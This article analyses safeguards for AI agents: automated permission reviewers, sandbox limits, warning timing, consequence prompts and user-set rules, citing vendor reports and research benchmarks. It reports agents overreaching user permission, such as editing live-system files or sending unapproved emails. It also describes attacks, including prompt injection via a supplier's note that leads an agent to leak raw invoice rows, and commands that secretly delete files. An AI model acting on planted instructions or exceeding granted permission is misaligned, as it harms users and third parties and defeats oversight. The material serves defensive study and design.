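Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published, also describes three customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started building his own version of auto mode before it existed. His version approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person through a messaging app. He now uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code. An engineer at Gusto found the reviewer's rare blocks reasonable because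 it explained them, but he checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic picked these customers, so we can't infer from them how many users are satisfied. But all three still had a human decide on actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

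Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The article doesn't report whether the updated reviewer also blocked more harmless actions, which users would notice first.

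### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. The main difference is that Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond the limits of a sandbox without network access. Codex does most of its work inside that sandbox, so Auto-review doesn't have to judge most of what it does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Auto-review stops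 for a person about 200 times less often.

OpenAI hasn't given a false-positive rate in the same form as Anthropic. It reports that in a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If the users were right every time, Auto-review wrongly denied the other 0.9%. But many users approve requests without reading them, so some of those denials may have been correct.

This 0.9% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Codex's reviewer gets only requests to leave the sandbox, while Claude Code's also gets many ordinary commands that are easy to approve. Seven denials per 10,000 actions of all kinds is very low, in large part because of the sandbox.

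Auto-review missed 9.7% of invented cases of overreach, while Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of real cases. The lower rate may not mean Auto-review is better, because invented cases can be more obvious than real ones. Auto mode itself missed a much smaller share of invented data leaks.

Auto-review also has access to more information than Claude Code's reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can read the results of tool calls and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. This should help it avoid false positives caused by missing information, such as the one involving the job number that the user never mentioned. The extra access also gives an attacker, or the agent itself, more opportunity to mislead the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found ways to make it approve actions it should have denied.

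Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Because it counts only recent reviews, a few scattered errors won't stop a long task. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, and some rules don't allow the user to overrule the reviewer.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times, using versions from July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For the OpenAI model, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so its safeguards prevented about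 two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

### A test made of ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results than Anthropic's. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests about running servers and releasing software. Each request had a clear aim but left out something that mattered, such as which items to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers had decided the correct verdict for each.

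Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues separate the actions that reached the reviewer from the edits that Claude Code allowed without review. The table gives reconstructed counts, which are the only set that fits their published rates.

| | Edit allowed without review | Reviewer allowed | Reviewer blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 51 | 64 | 27 | 142 |
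| **Harmless** | 42 | 47 | 22 | 111 |

Auto mode blocked 19.8% of all harmless actions, or 31.9% of those the reviewer judged. Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

Part of the gap comes from edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. These made up 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that went through. Anthropic skips them because it assumes version control makes them easy to inspect. But some project files describe live systems, and changing them can have the same effect as running a command. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often edited such files instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks. Agents might edit these files less often when all their commands work.

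The reviewer also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The cases were deliberately hard, because every request left it partly unclear how far the user's permission extended. Anthropic had already found that its reviewer is worst at judging this.

The same ambiguity explains the false positives. In ordinary programming, most commands look nothing like dangerous ones, so a reviewer can approve them easily, but in AmPermBench a harmless command might differ from a dangerous one only in its target. A reviewer that can't reliably tell where the user's permission ends will block some commands the user permitted and approve some the user didn't.

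The two sets of dangerous actions were also collected differently. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues judged every action that changed something, including ones a user might have overlooked. Leaving out the unnoticed cases probably makes Anthropic's 17% somewhat optimistic, though nobody knows by how much.

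Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work tested and don't claim to have refuted Anthropic's result. A programmer who gives precise instructions on a small project should expect a miss rate closer to Anthropic's, while someone who tells an agent to "tidy up the old servers" should expect one closer to that measured on AmPermBench.

Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill because it also depends on how many of the actions are dangerous. In AmPermBench, where more than half of the actions were dangerous, 27 of the 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%. Anthropic's error rates are much better, but at the assumed base rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000, they give a precision of only about 17%.

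### Commands that hide what they do

Reviewers that judge a command by its text have another weakness, which even precise instructions can't remove. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed in August that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version could stop a command that looks routine but fetches and runs malicious code.

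In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that sees only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so it can't catch more of the dangerous tools without also blocking more of the safe ones.

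Auto mode blocked few commands of either kind. It stopped 3.9% of the safe twins. Of the dangerous tasks, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a reviewer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, in which a legitimate request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without a reviewer. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. The agent without a reviewer also ran in a different program.

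The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network and records what the command does. A model then reads a short report of the effects, such as the files that changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm in the hidden-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks from 3.9% to 2.0%. In the broader set, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Better evidence reduced both false positives and misses, while Anthropic's second stage reduced false positives but increased misses.

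A further experiment supports this explanation. Outside Claude Code, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had the whole conversation but no report of effects, and 1.0% when it had the report. When the effects were predicted by a model rather than observed, harm fell, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because the predictions left the effects uncertain.

The hidden-tool tasks suit Caper well because a deleted or overwritten file is easy to see in a report. But a malicious program could behave harmlessly until it detected that it was no longer being tested. Caper also can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to run commands without network access, which breaks some legitimate ones. The reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command, a delay that is much easier for an agent than reading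 a prompt is for a person.

### Filters that the user can't switch off

Users can leave auto mode if its false blocks annoy them, but they cannot turn off the filters that a model's provider applies to requests, for instance to stop people getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These filters protect other people more than they protect the user, so the provider has a reason to keep them on even if nearly everyone they interrupt would rather turn them off.

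Precision is likely to be lower here than for an agent's commands, because the dangers are rarer. Suppose that one request in a million comes from someone trying to build a biological weapon, and that a filter catches every such request but also refuses one harmless request in 1,000. It would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile if the danger could kill many people. But the refusals would mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work, such as biologists and security researchers, so a low average rate would understate how often they are refused.

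A provider's filter can also stop an automated reviewer from judging an action. Claude Code's reviewer is a language model, so each review requires a request to a provider. Anthropic warns that a safety check separate from auto mode can refuse this request. Claude Code then blocks the action because it has no verdict. It doesn't notify the user, include the action in the list of recent blocks or count it towards the limits that would bring in the user.

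This could affect a programmer who is testing their own company's defences. Auto mode allows agents to write and review security-related code as part of a task, but the separate check might still block an action because of what the conversation contains. The programmer would see the action fail even though no rule in auto mode forbids it, and couldn't approve it from the usual list. In Lees and Lee's terms, this alarm is incomprehensible to the programmer, even if the provider had a good reason for it.

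Providers can make such refusals less disruptive without removing the filter. They can pass a doubtful request to a less capable model, so that a user with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. They can also verify the identity and work of professionals in the affected fields and apply looser filters to them. Vetting removes false refusals where they are most concentrated, but it requires effort from people who have done nothing wrong, and it leaves out students, hobbyists and others who can't prove a professional need. It also gives attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts, since those accounts have looser filters.

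## Deciding when an interruption is worth its cost

Automated reviewers can take over most decisions about an agent's actions, but some questions still go to the user. OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions included three such questions, while a single session in Claude Code's manual mode can include dozens. To decide which questions are worth asking, a designer has to compare the harm each is likely to prevent with the time it takes from the user.

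### A rule for when to ask

Write *p* for the chance that an action is harmful, *h* for the chance that the user catches the harm when the agent asks, *L* for the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and *c* for the cost of the interruption. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks first, the user pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss whenever they fail to catch the harm, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. Asking is worthwhile only if

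*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Herley's test for security advice has the same form, where *p* × *h* is how much the advice lowers a user's chance of becoming a victim.

The idea of judging interruptions by their expected value goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that analysed the emails a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and filled in the appointment if it was high. A needless question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but a user who wants the appointment would rather have it filled in than be asked about it.

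Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful action destroys an eight-hour day's work (28,800 seconds), and that a prompt takes ten seconds of the user's time. A user who catches every harmful action saves 0.001 × 28,800 ≈ 29 seconds per prompt on average, so the prompt is worth showing. A user who catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, saves only about 4 seconds per prompt, which is less than the ten seconds the prompt takes.

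The command and the danger are the same in both cases, so whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on who answers it. With these numbers, a user has to catch at least 35% of harmful actions to break even. The length of the interruption matters just as much. If a prompt takes 30 seconds, including the time to get back to other work, even a user who catches every harmful action is slightly worse off for answering it.

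The rule leaves out refusals for reasons other than danger. A user may refuse a harmless command by mistake, which makes the prompt less useful than the rule implies, or may notice that the agent is editing the wrong file, which makes the prompt more useful.

### How one prompt lowers the value of the next

The example treats the user's catch rate as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the prompt in the example saves 1.4 seconds. An extra prompt may therefore do harm beyond the time it takes, by making the user less likely to catch dangers in the others. To include this, write *S* for the total expected loss that the other prompts guard against, and *d* for the fall in the catch rate that one more prompt causes. The rule becomes

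*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + *d* × *S*

Suppose a session includes two commands that each have a 5% chance of destroying eight hours of work. Their combined expected loss is 2,880 seconds. If the user's catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points, which adds about 7 seconds to the expected loss from those two commands. Including the ten seconds needed to answer it, each needless prompt therefore loses the user about 17 seconds. Fifty needless prompts take more than eight minutes to answer and also reduce the time the user can expect to save by checking the two risky commands from 490 seconds to 144.

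These figures assume that repetition causes the whole decline, which Anthropic's experiment can't establish, so the extra harm may be smaller. Even so, designers should judge prompts as a set. If a company adds a prompt after every incident, each one may pass the simple rule even though the whole set protects users less than a shorter one would.

### Estimating the danger and the loss

An automated reviewer's verdict on an action gives a much better estimate of *p* than one average value applied to every action. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag from Claude Code's reviewer raises the chance that the action is dangerous to about 17%. Asking the user about a flagged action would then save about 11 minutes on average, even if the user caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions. Asking about an action that the reviewer had approved would save less than a second.

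The base rate is hard to estimate because harm is rare. A team that has seen 1,000 actions without any harm can't rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 330. At that rate, the prompt in the example would save an inattentive user 12 seconds instead of 4, and would be worth showing after all. Few teams have enough records to estimate the rate precisely, so they need data from many users. Records of approvals aren't enough, because people approve harmful actions too.

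Losses are also hard to estimate, because a rare disaster can account for most of the average. Suppose 99 in 100 harmful actions take ten minutes to undo and the hundredth destroys a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild. The average loss is about ten hours, although the typical loss is ten minutes. Most people who judge from their own experience will have seen only ten-minute losses, and will set *L* far too low.

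Designers can also reduce *L*. If a backup can restore the lost day's work in five minutes, the prompt saves even a perfect reader only 0.3 seconds on average. For most harm to files, a good backup therefore protects users better than a prompt, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### Harm that can't be undone, and harm to other people

Averages make sense for small losses that recur, because a user who occasionally loses ten minutes can expect to get them back through fewer prompts. But no number of saved seconds makes up for losing the only copies of family photographs. A designer can give such a loss a very large value, though nobody can say exactly how large. If the value has no limit, the rule requires a question before any action with the slightest chance of permanent harm, and users again get so many prompts that they stop reading them.

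Harm to other people raises a different problem, because the user loses time to the interruption while someone else suffers the loss it could prevent. If users bear only a tenth of the loss in the worked example, a perfect reader's own saving falls from 29 seconds to 3. That user gains by switching off a prompt that is worth showing when everyone's losses are counted. An employer or the agent's maker can base the threshold on the total loss instead, but the other people at risk still have no say in the threshold.

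### Waiting for a better moment

The timing of a question affects how much it disrupts the user and how likely the user is to answer it well. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) summarises earlier experiments in which interruptions usually made people slower, more error-prone and less happy, but did less harm at better moments in the task. Bailey and Konstan (2006) expected the gap between two tasks to be one of these better moments, because finishing one task frees mental resources that the next is not yet using.

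Bad timing also makes people handle the interruption itself badly, which matters more for safeguards. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension might request were malicious, and tested them until they knew the list. The participants then answered permission warnings in a brain scanner, sometimes while holding a seven-digit code in memory.

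| When the warning appeared | Share of warnings disregarded |
|---|---|
| While participants were remembering the code | 22.9% |
| Just after they had recalled the code | 8.8% |
| With no code to remember | 7.4% |

The participants knew the right answers, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Remembering a seven-digit code is also easier than most programming. Delaying the interruption until they had recalled the code removed nearly all of the harm, although the experiment was small and the task artificial.

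Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers on an online experiment with 856 people. Each saw a message offering to remove unwanted software from Chrome at one of nine moments, such as during a video or while waiting for a page to load. According to BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, 87% of those who saw it while transferring a confirmation code disregarded it. People paid the most attention after a video, after finishing with a website, or while a page was loading.

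A message about unwanted software can wait a few minutes if the software is already on the computer. An agent's permission prompt can wait too, but the agent can't take the action until the user answers. If the agent can work on another part of the task in the meantime, the delay matters little. Otherwise the user gets the result later, and may prefer to be interrupted.

LookOut already adjusted its timing in this way. Horvitz found that users wanted more time with longer emails before accepting help, so the program waited longer before offering it. He also noted that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for taking it. If the user didn't answer LookOut's question, the program displayed an apology and withdrew the question. A safeguard can also withdraw an unanswered question, but it must then leave the action undone.

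### Checkpoints in a long task

Fewer questions have mostly looked better so far, but in *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found a case where people preferred more. They studied agents that carry out long tasks on websites and in other programs, and usually let the user check the work only at the end. By then, a mistake in the second step may have spoiled every step after it.

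In a first study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one remarked of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When something went wrong, they mostly followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, the user goes through the steps in order to find the first mistake.
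3. **Correct:** the user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the shortest expected total time. Suppose the user last confirmed the work at step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no mistake) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first mistake at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

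Here *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*, and the sum runs over every step *m* between the two checks. Diagnosis covers the steps from the last check up to the mistake, and redoing covers the steps from the mistake up to the new check. Both take longer when checks are far apart, but the user spends more time confirming correct work when they are close together. A computer can find the best schedule by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

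The researchers then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the task.

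The time saved depended heavily on when the agent made its mistake. Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The comparison probably overstates the average benefit, because every task in it contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have none, and checkpoints would only add time to those. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with a simpler one, such as a single extra check halfway, so it shows that some intermediate checks help but not that the model's schedule is the best one.

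The result still suggests that fewer interruptions are not always better. People accepted these interruptions because they were likely to find a mistake. The simulated shopping agent had a 12.5% chance of a mistake at each step, so a check after four steps would find one about 41% of the time. If an agent asks before every command, each prompt has a 0.1% chance of finding a danger at the assumed base rate. As agents make fewer mistakes, checkpoints lose some of this advantage, and the spacing between them in the model increases.

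People's sense of risk was a poor guide to where checks were needed. Participants wanted more checks for important tasks and fewer for simple ones, but agents often failed at the shopping task, which many participants considered trivial.

The study concerns errors rather than safety, because the user confirms steps the agent has already taken. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should count money and risk as part of the cost and always require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. That check would have to come before the action.

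### Choosing between a warning, a question and a block

Besides asking the user, a safeguard can log an action, let it run with a warning, or block it. Logging and warning interrupt the user less than asking does, but neither stops the action, so they suit harm that the user can reverse. For harm that the user can't reverse, the choice is between allowing the action, asking the user, and blocking it.

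*B* is the time lost when a harmless action is blocked. The expected time lost by blocking is then (1 − *p*)*B*, since blocking prevents the loss from a harmful action but sometimes stops useful work. Comparing this with the expected time lost by allowing and by asking gives two thresholds, much like LookOut's. The table keeps the loss from a harmful action at 480 minutes and the interruption at ten seconds.

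| User's catch rate | Cost of a mistaken block | Ask if the chance of harm is | Block if it is higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 minutes | 0.03% to 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 13.6% | 30 minutes | 0.26% to 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 13.6% | 1 minute | never | 0.21% |

Asking the user is best in nearly every doubtful case if they read prompts perfectly. Blocking becomes better at a much lower chance of harm when the user is inattentive, and if the agent can also recover from a mistaken block within a minute, asking is never the best choice. This is a good argument for Claude Code's practice of blocking silently and letting the agent find another way, but it doesn't apply when a block leaves the task undone for hours.

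*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives each action one of four verdicts: allow, allow with a warning, hold for a person to review, or block. Its central rule is never to block a harmless action. When the system is unsure about an action that is probably legitimate, it may only warn or ask for a review. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of failure that ended the hospital trial of a hard stop, in which patients went without drugs they needed.

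No safeguard can follow the rule perfectly, because it would have to know in advance which actions are harmless. In practice, AgentTrust blocks only when it has strong grounds. Yang reports that it blocked no harmless action among 45,000, but these were replays of stored verdicts on three test sets, which contain about 380 different harmless actions. No false blocks among 380 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, higher than the 0.4% Anthropic reported for its reviewer. Yang, an independent researcher, also built and tested the system alone on prepared examples, although an outside annotator checked the labels of one set.

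The rule also turns some false alarms into reviews instead of removing them. In the best result on a set of 630 actions, 2.1% of harmless actions still got something other than a plain "allow". If that was a review, someone had to answer it. For an agent working overnight, a review that nobody answers until morning has the same effect as a block.

### A consumer assistant that asks more questions

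Few studies count violations and questions in the same test, although a designer needs both counts to judge the trade-off. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) counted both in September for Fo, a personal assistant that sends emails, makes calls and spends money. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, so these are a vendor's results for its own product.

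The researchers built a simulated world of businesses and people, with a language model playing the user. Some errands contained a trap. For example, the user might ask the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft without having approved sending it. Each trap had a matched control in which the user did want the assistant to act, so an assistant couldn't do well by refusing everything. The table compares Fo with three models that had the same tools and a one-sentence instruction, and with a version of Fo without its guardrails (the checks that run before an action takes effect).

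| Assistant | Trap runs with a violation | Controls passed | User's replies per trap run | User's replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 12% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 6% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Fo committed the fewest violations and needed the most replies. In the controls, where the user's answer was always yes, it needed seven times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the extra replies are worthwhile depends on how common traps are in real errands, which the study didn't measure. If 1 errand in 100 contains a trap, Fo needs about 160 extra replies for each violation it avoids compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each reply takes a minute, those replies are worthwhile only if a violation would lose the user more than about two and a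 half hours. If 1 errand in 10 contains a trap, Fo needs about 17 extra replies per violation avoided.

Most of the extra questions came from Fo's instructions and other software, not from its guardrails. Adding the guardrails cut the number of runs with violations from 20 to 10, with hardly any more replies. The assistant still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, but a guardrail held each one until the user answered. Asking at the moment of sending seems to use the user's attention efficiently, though a difference of ten runs is weak evidence.

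The guardrail for private information caused false alarms that a count of questions misses, because it could remove details from a message without asking. Most of the messages it changed lost something the user had wanted to share, such as their travel dates. None of these changes affected the grades, but recipients sometimes lacked information they needed.

The number of replies is also only a rough measure of the number of questions, because the simulated user sometimes replied to a progress report. About 11% of its decisions were wrong, and the researchers excluded 32 runs in which a mistake changed the grade. More importantly, unlike real users, the simulated user read every message and never got tired, so its catch rate was far higher than that of Anthropic's testers. Some of the emails that Fo's guardrails held back would go out anyway if a busy person approved them without reading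 them.

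## What a permission prompt should show, and rules set in advance

A well-timed permission prompt is little help if users can't tell what they are approving. Designers can make prompts more informative, or let users set some rules in advance so that fewer prompts appear. To find out how much control users have over an agent's permissions, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting individual users set them and tried five products: Claude and Claude Cowork from Anthropic, and Codex and two modes of ChatGPT from OpenAI. Individual settings matter because people want different things. One person may want an agent to share their passport details only with airlines, while another may also want it to share them with a small travel agency.

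The products often left users to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting a model whose decisions they could barely see or control. In May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that came under a permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex let users switch its automated reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

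The Claude chatbot let users set each permission in advance to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. A draft does no harm until someone sends it, so skipping the prompt probably spared most users a false alarm. But users who had chosen "Needs approval" couldn't know that a model was making some of the approval decisions, and the only stricter setting was "Blocked".

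Users also need to be able to change or revoke permissions they have granted. In Claude Cowork, they couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. Other products handled this better than most of the proposals, only six of which clearly let users change or revoke a permission. The products were tested from the outside and change often, so some of these faults may have been fixed.

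### Why a raw command is hard to judge

A programming agent might ask to run `git clean -fdx`, which deletes every file in the project folder that version control doesn't track. Those files might be only leftovers from an earlier build, or they might include the only copy of a dataset. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so even a programmer who knows the command has to check what is in the folder. Other commands run programs whose contents the prompt doesn't show, such as the setup scripts in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

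Sometimes a full description of the next step isn't enough either, because the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the user knows what the file contains.

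### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one kind and approved or denied 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest prompt showed only a short description of the action. Another showed the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A "full log" prompt added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done so far. The "consequence" prompt contained the same facts as the full log, but quoted the restriction at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

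| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, and it is less certain that organising those facts helped further. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and people, volunteers with the consequence prompt approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests than those with the full log, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For legitimate requests, the estimate is 1.7 points fewer, with a range from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more, so the consequence prompt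 may have made people slightly more suspicious of all requests. They decided about five seconds faster per request with the consequence prompt than with the log.

The consequence prompt didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to read closely. With the consequence prompt, they stopped 31 more of every 100 malicious requests than with the short description, but they took about 17 seconds longer to answer each prompt and refused 6 more of every 100 legitimate requests. Even if users read as closely at the assumed base rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, they would spend about 15 more hours reading and refuse about 190 more harmless actions for each additional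 danger they caught.

Detailed prompts work much better when they appear only for the few actions that an automated reviewer has flagged as doubtful. About 17% of the flagged actions in the earlier example were dangerous. For each additional dangerous action caught, users would spend about five minutes reading and mistakenly refuse one more safe action.

The software also has to get the consequence right. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make other files, and tested it separately on 240 prepared cases. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 harmless cases. This means 95.5% of its alerts were correct, but only because half of the cases were violations. If one in 1,000 actions were a violation, the same error rates would make about 2% of alerts correct. A confident but wrong summary could also mislead people more than a bare log does, though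 the experiment didn't test this. The researchers therefore advise linking each statement to the recorded steps behind it and showing any gap in the evidence.

### Letting people set rules in advance

Improving what prompts show doesn't reduce their number. Standing rules might, because the user decides in advance whether the agent may always take a kind of action, may never take it, or must always ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 Americans who didn't work in software.

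Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient.

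One group approved or denied each action. In another, an automated reviewer ran 8 actions and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The "own rules" group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

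| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but people who wrote them blocked less overreach than people who approved each action. Yan estimates that difference at 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between rules and the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the requested actions still ran in all three groups.

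The rules saved little time in one day, because writing them took about half a minute per person and participants saved only 45 seconds on prompts. A user who kept the same rules for a month would save more.

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total, and 199 of these led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of the prompts and denied 66. "Never" rules blocked another 31 cases, and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants had therefore approved by hand 133 of the 148 cases that ran.

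### Why people approved more under their own rules

The strictest participants may have chosen "never", so that the prompts went mainly to more permissive people. This selection could raise the approval rate for prompts, but it can't explain why more overreaching actions ran across the whole group, strict participants included.

Careless clicking doesn't explain the result well either, because people who set their own rules took about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for people asked to approve every action. Their prompts were also more precise, with about 52% concerning overreach, compared with 39% for the other group. If greater precision alone made people heed prompts, the group with rules should have refused more overreach.

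Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Someone who has just chosen "ask" for spending may see the prompt as confirmation that the system is working and feel that they have already planned for the purchase. Yan can't test this explanation, because the groups differed in more than who wrote the rules. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so they apparently didn't notice that their own rules protected them less.

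The breadth of the categories explains some of the "ask" rules. A participant who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass. But both actions involving private information were overreach, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. That was reasonable, because they didn't know what would come up that day. If all 35 had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, closing most of the gap with people who approved each action.

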